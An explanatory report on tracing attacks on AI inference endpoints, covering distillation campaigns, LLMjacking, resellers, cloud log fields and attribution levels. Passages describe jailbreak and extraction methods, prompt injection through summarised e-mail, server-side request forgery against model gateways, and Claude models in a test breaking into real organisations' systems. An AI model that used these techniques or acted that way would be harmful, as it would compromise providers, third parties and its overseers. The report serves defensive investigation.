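# Tracing the source of attacks on AI inference endpoints

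## What counts as an attack on an AI inference endpoint, and what is there to trace?

An inference endpoint is a network address at which a deployed AI model accepts prompts and returns outputs. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run endpoints for their own models, cloud platforms run others, and most software that relies on a large language model sends requests to one of these endpoints. Some of those requests are hostile, but they look much like the rest. Attribution, a reasoned judgement about who is responsible for an attack, has to start from this traffic. The issue became diplomatic in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of copying its Claude models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting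 Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

### The path of a request

A shop's website might have a chat window for complaints. When a customer types a question, the shop's program adds its own instructions, and perhaps the order history, and sends the whole text, called the prompt, to a model provider. The program also sends an API key, a long secret string that the provider issued when the shop opened an account. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands that lets one program use another.) The account is the provider's record of the shop, with a name, an e-mail address and a means of payment. One account can have many keys, and anyone with a copy of a key can use it.

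The request arrives at a gateway, the server between the internet and the model. The gateway checks who is calling, enforces rate limits and content policies, returns the answer and bills for it, according to *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of models sold as a service. Behind the gateway, a serving engine groups the request with other customers' requests and runs them together on shared processors. The model reads and writes in tokens, fragments of text that are often shorter than a word, and the bill depends on how many the request uses.

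The provider, or the cloud platform that hosts the model, writes a log record of the request. The record normally holds metadata, which is information about the request other than its text: account, key, network address, time, client software, and sometimes the route the request took. The text may be in the same log, in a separate one, or not stored at all, depending on settings and how long the provider keeps data. Nothing in the record marks a request as hostile. When intruders tested stolen credentials on Amazon's cloud in 2024, the platform's activity log recorded their test calls to a model as seemingly legitimate requests, according to Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* (2024).

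The shop's customer does not appear in the account data because he has no key and no contract with the provider, which sees only the shop. Zhou and colleagues list resellers and aggregation platforms as regular parties to such a service. If the shop buys its access from a reseller, the provider may see only the reseller.

### Five hostile uses

An attacker may only want to find endpoints that respond. Enumeration means sending test requests to many addresses or model names and noting which ones answer. In a case that the cloud-security company Sysdig described in 2024, intruders used stolen cloud credentials to probe ten hosted model services, checking what the credentials allowed and how the services were configured. An attacker can also identify the model behind an address. LLMmap, a research tool that Zhou and colleagues cite, distinguishes 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after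 eight exchanges.

Those intruders had stolen the credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites, and meant to sell model access to other criminals while the account's owner paid. Sysdig calls this LLMjacking. By September of that year, the buyers included people a model provider had banned and entities in sanctioned countries, and the possible cost to a victim had risen to over $100,000 a day, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024).

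Other attackers try to copy the model. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) groups these attacks by whether they take the model's behaviour, examples from its training data, or valuable prompts. A few attacks recover parameters. Zhou and colleagues describe one that reconstructed a single layer of OpenAI production models for less than $20, using probability values that the interface returned with the text. Providers then restricted the features that made it possible. The large campaigns now in dispute try to copy behaviour instead, by collecting answers in bulk. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) puts one of them at over 100,000 prompts.

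Testing safeguards, or jailbreaking, means searching for inputs that make the model do what its provider trained it to refuse. It can need far less traffic. One automated method that Zhou and colleagues survey uses a second model to rewrite the prompt repeatedly and needs about twenty queries. In another, the attacker works out the wording on an open-source model, then uses it on the commercial one. An investigator who looks for high traffic volume will probably miss both.

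The purpose of a request is also hard to judge. APT31, a China-based group that Google Threat Intelligence Group classifies as state-sponsored, posed as a security researcher trying out a tool when it used Google's Gemini model. Real security researchers have also done things that looked hostile. In early July 2026, a team got models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to write out reasoning that the companies keep hidden. OpenAI recorded a campaign with the same aim that month, as Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

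Attackers can also use an endpoint as a tool against third parties, who may have no dealings with the model's provider. The Iranian group APT42 used Gemini to research people and organisations before approaching them under a pretext. HONESTCUE, malware that Google Threat Intelligence Group found in September 2025, sends a fixed prompt to Gemini's API, receives code in reply, and compiles and runs it in the infected machine's memory. That code then downloads more malware.

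Of these five uses, only copying and safeguard testing target the model itself. Credit theft and attacks on third parties use a model, and enumeration may prepare for any of the others. This difference determines where the evidence is. A provider that suspects copying can start with its own logs, but the trail of a stolen key starts in the cloud account of the customer who lost it, and HONESTCUE's starts on an infected computer.

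Reports often confuse groups that use a model in their operations with groups that attack the model itself. Google Threat Intelligence Group described state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia using Gemini in their operations, but it saw none of the state-backed groups it tracks attack a frontier model directly in 2025. The copying attempts came from private companies and researchers. Merging these findings would suggest that state hackers were stealing Gemini, which Google did not report. The press has also described copying as a break-in. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes foreign entities "cracking into" American networks to extract models, although the technique works through the same interface that paying customers use.

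### Distillation

That technique is distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from data that another (the teacher) produces. The term originally meant training the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible output, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*. It now also covers training on a stronger model's answers or reasoning, and using the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work. Distillation is common and in itself lawful. AI laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) concedes while accusing its rivals, and Google's cloud business offers distillation to customers. University researchers also publish their use of other companies' models. According to a Reuters investigation summarised in Mediafax's *China își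 antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A distillation campaign, by contrast, is organised and lacks permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes "the systematic and unauthorized use of one model’s outputs or reasoning" to train, reproduce or improve another model.

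Permission can be a hard test to apply. Providers generally forbid customers to build competing models from their outputs, but Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a case that is hard to judge by that rule. A developer uses a GPT model to make training data for a small tool that turns PDF files into clean text. The tool then produces a large body of text, and a third model is trained on it. It is unclear whether the third model is "distilled from GPT", and the GPT endpoint's logs would show only the first stage.

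### Four levels of "who did it"

Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates three answers to the question of responsibility: a machine, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. For endpoints, it is useful to split the last of these into organisation and state, which gives four levels: machine, operator, organisation and state. The public accusations of 2026 already treat organisations and states differently. NSA, CISA and FBI assert without qualification that six companies ran distillation campaigns, but they say only that the Chinese government was likely aware, which is a much weaker claim than saying it directed them.

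An invented case shows how identifying the source of an attack at one level can leave the next unknown. A provider finds 60,000 requests in nine days, all asking for worked solutions to accounting problems. All come from one address, which identifies the machine as a rented server in Rotterdam. Any number of people could have used the server, but the hosting company's records lead investigators to the operator, a freelance programmer in Porto who admits that he wrote and ran the script. He cannot tell them who he was working for, because a broker hired him by e-mail, paid him through an online wallet and had him put the answers in a shared folder, which staff at two AI companies opened. Months later, investigators find an invoice from the broker to one of the companies for the job, which leaves no serious doubt about which organisation was behind it. A state investment fund owns a fifth of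 that company, but this does not show that any official ordered the collection or knew about it.

Each step in the case required a different kind of evidence, and more log data from the endpoint would not have supplied the missing evidence. Even after tracing an attack to a machine, investigators often cannot identify its operator. Lin points out that an internet provider may keep its record of who held an address only briefly, or may share one address among many customers.

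Investigators also do not have to work through the levels in order. They may learn something about the organisation involved before they have fully identified the operators. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI had tied the core of the July 2026 campaign to people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but was unsure whether all the operators it had seen were a single actor.

Lin stresses that how far up an investigation must go depends on how the result will be used. A provider that wants the queries to stop can close the accounts without knowing who opened them, but a lawsuit requires identifying a defendant, and a diplomatic protest requires identifying a government.

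### When nobody has broken in

An ordinary intrusion investigation begins when a system misbehaves. In Lin's account, a file disappears or a machine freezes, and investigators work backwards through a chain of compromised computers, checking each for traces such as malware that contacts the next address. An attack on an inference endpoint may leave no such signs, because the model simply answers questions, as it was built to do. Google Threat Intelligence Group observes that someone who wants a company's AI technology no longer has to break into its network, since they can attempt to copy it through legitimate API access. OpenAI says the operators in its case manipulated exchanges with the model without breaking encryption or compromising a database. Investigators therefore have to show that an attack took place before asking who was behind it, and for both tasks they must rely mostly on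 queries and account records.

*Six signals for threat attribution*, a guide to conventional cases, recommends weighing the victim, the targeting intent, the attacker's working methods, the tools, traces of identity and the infrastructure. At an endpoint, the tools may be just a short script that never leaves the attacker's machine. Investigators have to infer intent and working methods from the queries, and must rely mostly on account records and request metadata for identity and infrastructure.

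A single query is weak evidence of an attack. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes copying a model as sending many individually plausible queries, so suspicion builds up only over a window of traffic. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete and transparent reasoning. Any consultant might write that prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

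LLMjacking and HONESTCUE are exceptions. LLMjacking does involve a break-in, but to the customer's systems rather than the provider's. HONESTCUE left malware samples that analysts could take apart to learn what its query was for. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that the malware's fixed prompt is not malicious on its own, and a provider who saw only the prompt would have had little reason to object.

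The absence of a break-in also changes the legal position. Sokhansanj argues that distillers get access through ordinary keys and subscriptions, and that breaching the terms of service has not generally violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling. He says that using false identities, or opening new accounts to get round a ban, might violate it. If he is right, account records matter in court at least as much as the content of the queries. Part of his argument was soon out of date. Writing in July 2026, he saw no evidence that distillers were obtaining full hidden reasoning, and allowed that the case for trade-secret theft would look different if they were. By October, Tom's Hardware was citing a report in which Anthropic said that Moonshot had got Claude to write out its full hidden reasoning.

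A provider that keeps its logs can have a record of every prompt an attacker sent and every answer the model gave, whereas the victim of an intrusion often has to guess what the intruder saw. Hardly anyone outside the provider has that record. Anthropic's public account of the campaigns against it consists of totals, descriptions and one approximated prompt, and outsiders cannot get the underlying logs to test the accusation.

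## Did the queries enter by an internal or a public route?

Logs usually show how a hostile request reached the model, even when they show little about who sent it. Knowing the route narrows the list of suspects. Anyone with a payment card can open an account on a public API, but a request that came through a staff tool points to an employee, a contractor, or an outsider who has gained some control over their systems. Some routes are hard to classify as internal or public, and a request can look internal when it isn't.

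### The access routes

A developer that hosts a large model may receive requests by seven routes:

- Staff tools, such as the chat windows and debugging consoles that employees use.
- Evaluation and training systems, in which automated jobs send the model prompts to test it or to produce training data.
- Contractors' environments, where outside firms test models or grade their answers.
- Private cloud connections, which carry a large customer's requests without crossing the public internet.
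- The public API, open to anyone with an account and a key.
- Consumer apps, whose servers send the user's text to the model.
- Cloud platforms, such as Amazon's Bedrock, which sell access to models from several developers.

A reseller sells on access that it gets through one of these routes, so it adds no new way in.

On some of these routes, a query from outside can appear to come from an internal address. With a consumer app, the model's gateway may receive only the address of the app's server, which is in the developer's own data centre. A query sent over a private cloud connection comes from a private network address, even though the sender is an outside customer.

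Evaluation traffic can look more hostile than a real attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models, deliberately running without cyber safeguards, reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment. According to Hamit's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models were instructed to break into simulated systems and retrieve hidden information, but broke into real systems instead. A filter that looked only at the text of such prompts would probably flag them, and only the records of the test jobs would show that the developer had ordered the work.

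### From the log record to the route

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs Bedrock, logs cloud activity with its CloudTrail service. Google Cloud keeps audit logs for its own model platform. The table lists the most useful fields from AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* and *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*, and from Google Cloud's *AuditLog*.

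| Question | AWS CloudTrail | Google Cloud audit log | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model? | `modelId`, `resources` | `resourceName` | Good, if the developer knows what was running where that day |
| Which service took the call? | `eventSource`, `vpcEndpointId` | `serviceName` | High, because the platform writes it |
| Whose credential? | `userIdentity` | `principalEmail`, `serviceAccountKeyName` | High for the credential, low for the person |
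| From what address? | `sourceIPAddress` | `callerIp` | High for the last machine in the chain, unless a label replaces the address |
| With what software? | `userAgent` | `callerSuppliedUserAgent` | Low, because the client writes it |
| When? | `eventTime` | `time` | High, but the two fields mark different moments |

Investigators can start by identifying the deployment, a running copy of a particular model version. Elastic, which makes log-search software, publishes a sample request log from Google's model platform with separate fields for the endpoint and the deployed model. If the developer never offered that version to customers, the public API is an unlikely route. One of the models in Anthropic's tests was an internal research model not intended for release, and a log entry for such a model would point to staff, evaluation jobs or contractors. Investigators still have to check the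 settings for the day of the queries, since someone may have opened an internal version to the public by mistake.

A restricted release narrows down the possible sources much less. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to about 40 companies, but David Lindner of the security firm Contrast Security said that thousands of people at those companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*).

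The next step is to check which gateway took the request. Calls to Bedrock's older and newer endpoints carry different `eventSource` values. An entry in `vpcEndpointId` means the request came over a private connection from a customer's network inside the cloud, and a companion field identifies the account that owns the connection. The receiving service generates a request number, which the sender cannot choose. A mismatch between regions is often benign, because Bedrock can run a request in a different region from the one that recorded it.

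The investigator can next check the credential. CloudTrail's `userIdentity` field shows whether a request used a named user's credentials, temporary ones, or the authority of another AWS service. A client normally signs a request with an AWS key, using the secret part of the key to compute a code that AWS checks, without sending the secret itself. A bearer token is sent with the request, and anyone with a copy can use it. Bedrock's newer endpoint records which method the caller used in the `callWithBearerToken` field, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. If the value is true, the investigator has more places to search for a leak, because any proxy that decrypted the request could have copied the token.

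Even a failed login leaves some evidence. AWS's sample record for a gateway used by AI agents lists the account as "anonymous" but still includes the source address and client software.

Many requests come from programs, which use their own accounts, called service accounts. Google's log can record which key a service account used. It can also include a delegation history, which identifies the person or program that started a chain of calls between Google services. This history is useful because the account on the final call may belong to a program that handles requests for thousands of people.

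A computer that opens a connection to the gateway cannot easily fake its network address, because it has to receive the replies. But if the request passed through proxies, the address at the gateway is the last proxy's. Many proxies therefore record the address from which they received the request in a header (a line of text ahead of the request's content), usually named `X-Forwarded-For`. A client can also write this header itself, so an investigator should rely only on the part that the company's own proxy added and treat the rest as the client's claim.

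Cloud platforms sometimes log a label instead of a source IP address. AWS usually writes "AWS Internal" and a number for events that AWS itself originated, and Google writes "private" when one of its cloud services calls another inside its production network. In both labels, "internal" or "private" refers to the cloud company's systems, so neither label shows whether the request came from inside the AI developer.

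Google's label "gce-internal-ip" is even easier to misread, because it seems to indicate an insider. It appears when the caller is a virtual machine that has no external address and belongs to a different organisation from the resource it called. For a machine in the same organisation, the log gives the internal address itself. The label therefore suggests a caller from another organisation, perhaps a contractor or just another tenant of Google's cloud.

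Client software details are weaker evidence because the client supplies them, and Google Cloud warns that it does not authenticate them. AWS's sample Bedrock record includes the versions of the caller's operating system and programming language, and a sudden change in these is worth investigating.

The investigator also compares the endpoint's log with records kept elsewhere in the company. A genuine staff request should match a recent sign-in on a laptop the company manages, and an evaluation prompt should match a scheduled job with a named owner. Labels inside the request add little evidence. Bedrock's newer endpoint copies customer-supplied labels, such as a team name, into the log word for word, so a thief with a stolen key could supply the same label. Records count as separate evidence only if an intruder would have had to tamper with separate systems to produce them, so four matching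 fields that one infected laptop could have generated count as one piece of evidence.

### Outside traffic that looks internal

A thief with a stolen staff key sends requests under a valid employee account. The network address may reveal the theft if the employee has never used it before, and the device register may reveal it if the employee's laptop was switched off at the time. Neither helps if the thief works through malware on the employee's laptop. The laptop's security log is then the best evidence, because it can show which program opened the connection.

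A build machine, which assembles and tests software automatically, often holds keys to other systems and runs at all hours. An intruder who controls one can send prompts from a trusted address with a real service account. The job records are then more useful than the gateway's log. A prompt sent when no job was running, or by a job that has no reason to call a model, needs an explanation. The intruder may have got in through a software component that the machine downloaded. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes such a case at Mercor, an AI recruitment company. A group called TeamPCP had compromised the open-source tool LiteLLM, and another group, Lapsus$, used that compromise to attack Mercor. Whoever tampered with a component may therefore not be who sent the queries.

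Server-side request forgery lets an attacker send queries from inside a company's network without a stolen key. Many web applications fetch an address that the user supplies, for example to preview a link. If the application does not check the address, the attacker can supply one that exists only on the internal network. The application's server then makes the request, and the model's gateway records the server's address and any credential the server adds.

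How much the attacker gains depends on which parts of the request he controls. A GET request asks for information, and a POST request submits it. On Bedrock's newer endpoint, listing the models is a GET and sending a prompt is a POST. A link previewer normally sends only GETs, so on an endpoint with that design it might reveal model names but could not submit a prompt. Investigators can find the forgery in the application's access log, which should contain the attacker's request with the internal address in it. Attackers can also use such a forgery to obtain a cloud server's temporary credentials. Later queries made with those credentials carry the server's identity but come from an address the server has never had.

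An internal application can also pass on an outsider's text while working as designed. Suppose a company uses a model to summarise incoming e-mail, and one message contains instructions to the model. The request reaches the gateway from the right application and address, with the right credential, and only the text comes from outside. An audit log is unlikely to reveal this, because Google's format excludes user-generated content and AWS's sample Bedrock record contains no prompt. The investigator needs the mail system's log, or the application's record of which message it was processing.

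An intruder may also have broader access to the company's systems. Agents run by the start-up Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems through flaws in third-party software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The case became public in October 2026. Anthropic said the agents reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but no source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The article gives no indication that the agents queried a model from those systems, but the case shows why an investigator should not treat a company address as proof that an employee sent a request.

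### Insider or stolen credential?

A request made with an employee's key from an unfamiliar address may come from someone who stole the key or from the employee in a new location. The endpoint's log can be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside that log.

If an employee was in a recorded meeting when prompts were sent from her account, she probably did not type them, though a script she had set up could have sent them. Finding her key in a public code repository, or password-stealing malware on her machine, shows that someone else could have had the key, but not that they used it. Prompts that show detailed knowledge of her projects may also have come from a thief who had read her files.

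Some companies tie credentials to a chip in each laptop so that nobody can copy them to another machine. A request made with these credentials points to one laptop, but malware on that laptop could still have sent it. Until there is evidence of who sent the request, a report should say only that it used an employee's credentials.

Insiders can also use the public route. An employee who queries a released model at home, from a personal account, may look like any other customer in the gateway's log. Clues are more likely to be in the text of the queries, such as the name of an unannounced project, or in the developer's record of connections from work laptops. A contractor may leave even fewer clues, because the developer usually doesn't control the contractor's laptop or network.

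### A restricted model and a vendor's environment

In April 2026, unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. A later bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), adds that Anthropic reported revoking the access and had no other access-control concerns.

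Most of the other published details come from Bloomberg, which relied on an unnamed person, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic's statement does not cover how the users found the model or whose credentials they used. The confirmed facts establish that the users got in through a contractor's environment, but not whether someone at the vendor took part or only lost control of a password.

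### Three records that disagree

In a hypothetical case, a developer's internal gateway logs a prompt asking a research model that customers cannot access to write out its hidden reasoning. The investigator collects three records, all timestamped in UTC.

| | Model gateway | Device register | Webhook tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:07 | 18:40:00 the evening before | 02:11:52 |
| Identity | Service account in the name of M. Okafor | M. Okafor's laptop | Trial customer 5519 |
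| Address seen | 10.20.4.17 | 10.20.1.66 | 203.0.113.80 |
| Address claimed | 10.20.1.66 | None | None |
| Event | Request of 2,318 bytes | Laptop leaves the office network | Test message of 2,318 bytes to the model gateway |

The webhook tester is a public tool that lets customers send their own message to a web address to check that their server can receive it.

The gateway received the queries from 10.20.4.17, the server that runs the webhook tester. That server adds a service account's credential to every call it makes to the gateway, and the account is in the name of Okafor, an engineer, because she set it up. The gateway's record also gives her laptop's address as the claimed address, so taken alone it seems to show her at her desk. But the claimed address comes from a header that the sender could write, and the laptop had left the network more than seven hours earlier.

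The tester's record is timestamped 135 seconds before the gateway's because the tester's clock was slow. The tester sends the gateway a routine health check every ten minutes, and all that night the timestamps for these checks were 134 to 136 seconds earlier in its log than in the gateway's. Once the investigator corrects for this, the two entries coincide, and the sizes match as well.

A message from an outside account made the webhook tester send a prompt to an internal model. This was server-side request forgery, so Okafor did not type the prompt at her desk. But the records do not fully clear her, because she could have opened a trial account from home and would have known the gateway's internal address. To get further, the investigator needs the account's sign-up and payment records and an explanation of how its user knew which address to target.

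### Gaps in the evidence

An empty search result means little unless the investigator has confirmed that logging was on. Google's platform records ordinary model calls in Data Access logs, which are off by default, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*. AWS automatically logs standard prompts to Bedrock's older endpoint, but customers have to turn on and pay for logging of prompts to the newer one. Even with that logging on, a search or alarm that looks only for the older endpoint's `eventSource` will miss those prompts. Prompts sent by evaluation jobs are also not logged by default, according to AWS's *CloudTrail management events in model evaluation jobs*, so an internal route may leave a less complete record than a public one.

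An investigator may also lack permission to see a log. Google's standard Logs Viewer role does not cover Data Access logs in the default storage, so an investigator with only that role would see none of the prediction calls even if the company had recorded them all.

A Bedrock customer can keep the text of its prompts by setting up invocation logging, which stores the data in the customer's own cloud account. AWS recommends a second log that records who reads, uploads or deletes those files. This second log matters when the suspect is an insider who could have tampered with the files afterwards.

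Some customers pay for or insist on zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not store their prompts. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a system in September 2026 that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Such monitoring can catch an attack in progress, but an investigator may later have an alert and no prompt to check it against, and may have to ask the customer for a copy.

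Log retention also limits how far back an investigation can go. A CloudTrail customer who has set up no long-term storage can see only recent events, and Google suggests copying audit logs elsewhere to keep them longer. Old records can reveal incidents months later. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, the earliest from April. It reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

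Investigators need to compare log times carefully even when every clock is right. AWS's `eventTime` records when a request was completed, while the `time` field in Google's request data records when the request's last byte arrived. If a model takes four minutes to write an answer, records of the same exchange in the two formats could be four minutes apart. CloudTrail's log files are also in no particular order, and some entries arrive late or need correction. AWS marks these entries with the reason, such as a delivery delay. An investigator who searches only on the day of the incident may miss them.

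Counting log entries instead of calls can make a campaign look several times larger than it was. When Bedrock streams an answer, AWS records one event for the call and another when the answer is complete. If the customer also logs AWS data events, each of the two appears twice, so a single prompt can produce four entries.

Logging practices also change, sometimes without notice. Until 8 July 2024, CloudTrail recorded an error code and message when certain invalid Bedrock calls failed. *Bedrock Slip* reports that Sysdig researchers then noticed a change, which AWS told them was intended but not yet documented. Thieves often test stolen keys with calls that fail, so an analyst comparing cases from before and after that date has to know how each period recorded failures.

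Another company often holds the missing record. When one action involves two AWS accounts, CloudTrail can give each account its own entry and put the same `sharedEventID` in both, so the owners can match them. A developer and its contractor usually have no shared identifier unless they have agreed to pass a common request number between their systems. Without one, they have to match entries by time, size and address, as in the invented case. The contractor also has to be willing to share its logs, and may be reluctant if the logs show that its own security failed.

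## Who is behind a reseller, a shared account or a stolen key?

A provider may know which account sent a prompt, but the account's owner may not know the person who wrote it. That person could have gained access through a reseller, a broker, a colleague who shares the password or a thief. The provider's log normally covers only the last step before the prompt reaches the model, so investigators have to work out which accounts are connected and then find someone who kept a record of who used them.

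### Transfer stations and aggregators

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and a large resale trade meets the demand there. Much of it runs through transfer stations, grey-market proxies that resell access to AI models and hide who the end user is. A station's operator pools accounts with a provider and issues the station's own keys to customers. When a customer sends a prompt with one of these keys, the station checks the customer's balance, picks an account from the pool, swaps the key for that account's credential and forwards the prompt. The provider sees the station's address and the pooled account, and only the station can match the request to the customer.

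The security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 of these relays in eight days of scanning and later counted more than 80,000, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026). Of the first 10,867, 9,456 ran sub2api, a program anyone can download from GitHub, and most of the rest ran its predecessor. The latest version manages users, bills each one separately and can audit their prompts. Many operators therefore probably hold the records an investigator needs, but they have strong reasons to refuse a request for them. Going to the hosting companies instead would not be quicker, because the relays were on 457 networks and no single host had more than about 11% of them.

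The number of relays is a poor guide to how many people are copying models. In one cluster, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays, and over eight days they uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. Seventeen relays sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API, uploading about 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Markovic reports that this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but Team Cymru could not read the prompts and so could not confirm any purpose. Ordinary use of a programming assistant could also produce such a ratio, because the assistant typically resends the whole conversation, including the files under discussion, with each request and may get back only a few lines.

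Aggregators are more open businesses that offer many developers' models through one interface. NSA, CISA and FBI list them among the routes that the six Chinese companies used, alongside the providers' own APIs, remote cloud platforms and transfer stations. The agencies add that aggregators automatically obscure data about their users. Removing a customer's details before passing on a prompt also protects the customer's privacy, so it is not a sign of bad intent, but the provider then has to ask the aggregator who the customer was. An aggregator that trades under its own name can receive a court order, while the operator of a transfer station may be known only by a nickname on a messaging app.

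### Where the accounts come from

Anthropic calls the account networks behind these resellers "hydra clusters", because a new account replaces each one the company bans. The networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and other companies' cloud platforms. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant for copying Claude with requests from unrelated customers. By October 2026, Anthropic was describing networks with hundreds of thousands of accounts, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*.

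Because of this mixing, even a single account may have several users. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes an account that someone opened with a randomly generated e-mail address and ran through anonymising servers in the United States. Investigators traced the operator's logins to proxies that a banned account farm had also used. The account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a state-linked laboratory. An investigator who assumed the account had one user would have attributed the other customers' messages to the applicant.

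Anthropic can require suspicious users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. Brokers have responded by paying real people to pass the check. Cheng, in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, interviewed a 24-year-old woman who opened an account and bought a subscription using an e-mail address and a payment card that brokers had posted in a group chat. She earned about a dollar and never learned who would use the account. Sellers also openly advertise help with identity checks, and in November 2026 the Indonesian publication Siberaman found 16 such sellers online with a total of 28 listings. An investigator who obtains the verified name on such an account will therefore find a real person who knows nothing about the queries.

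Some of these accounts are rented. A seller whom Cheng followed said that both the customer and the person who registered the account could use it, so logins to one account from both Sumatra and Shenzhen don't necessarily mean that the password was stolen. Cheng also found that the network existed before the Claude trade. One broker said that mostly the same people had already been passing identity checks for cryptocurrency exchanges, so the exchanges' records might help identify the broker.

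A company name may be no more informative. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports that resellers have set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign enterprise contracts with Anthropic or Amazon Web Services. The claim is third-hand, from the American outlet The Information via the South Korean newspaper The Chosun, but it is plausible. If it is right, some of the traffic comes from properly registered firms with signed contracts.

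Shared subscriptions hide users more simply. A premium subscription gives one person a large allowance for a flat monthly fee. NSA, CISA and FBI report that the Chinese companies bought these subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers to save money. The sub2api software can convert a subscription into API access, which lets programs use an allowance meant for a person. The provider then sees what looks like one subscriber working on several projects at once, at all hours. A small design studio that shares one login to save money would look similar on a smaller scale.

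### From a stolen key to a name

A stolen key still has a legitimate user, unlike most accounts in a transfer station's pool, and that user's requests continue alongside the thief's. The investigator has to separate the two streams, perhaps by address and time of day, and cancelling the key would interrupt the victim's business. Thieves also supply resellers, and Anthropic says that proxy services often use credentials stolen from legitimate companies or individuals.

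Figures for the trade mostly mix stolen access with access bought under false pretences. Of sub2api's 26 commercial sponsors, 15 sell access through relays, seven sell residential proxies (which route traffic through home internet connections) and two sell accounts. Team Cymru believes that the account sellers exploit promotional offers and possibly steal credentials. One online shop that Cheng examined in November 2026 charged $80 a month for Claude Pro and $180 for the larger Max plan, plus $20 for passing the identity check, but such prices don't show whether the access is stolen.

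Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows how investigators can get from stolen keys to named people. In July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using keys belonging to paying customers of its Azure OpenAI Service to generate images that broke its rules. The keys identified only the victims, and Microsoft's complaint said it did not know exactly how the group had obtained all of them. But the group had also built a program called de3u, in which users typed their image requests, and a proxy that passed the requests to Azure with a stolen key attached. The software's authors, users and website gave investigators other leads to follow.

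In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. The court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. After the filings became public in January 2025, members of the group speculated, in channels Microsoft was monitoring, about who the defendants were, and some suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. In February, Microsoft amended its complaint to name four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had identified two more in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

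Microsoft sorted the network into people who created the tools, people who adapted and supplied them, and people who used them to make images. An investigator who found only the users could not have concluded that they stole the keys, or even that they knew whose keys they were using. The names are allegations in a civil lawsuit, which requires weaker proof than a criminal conviction.

### Linking the accounts

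Linkage means showing that the same party controls several accounts, keys or addresses, without necessarily identifying that party. A hundred accounts may be linked because one laboratory uses them all, or because one broker opened them for a hundred buyers.

Payment records are often the best place to start, since a card is harder to replace than an e-mail address. Anthropic found shared payment methods among the accounts it attributed to the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. But a company may pay for forty employees' subscriptions with one card, and in the Indonesian trade a shared card leads to the broker who handed it out. If the card is stolen, its owner is another victim. Banks and payment firms can also issue virtual card numbers by the thousand, which weakens this evidence further because one operator can give each account its own number.

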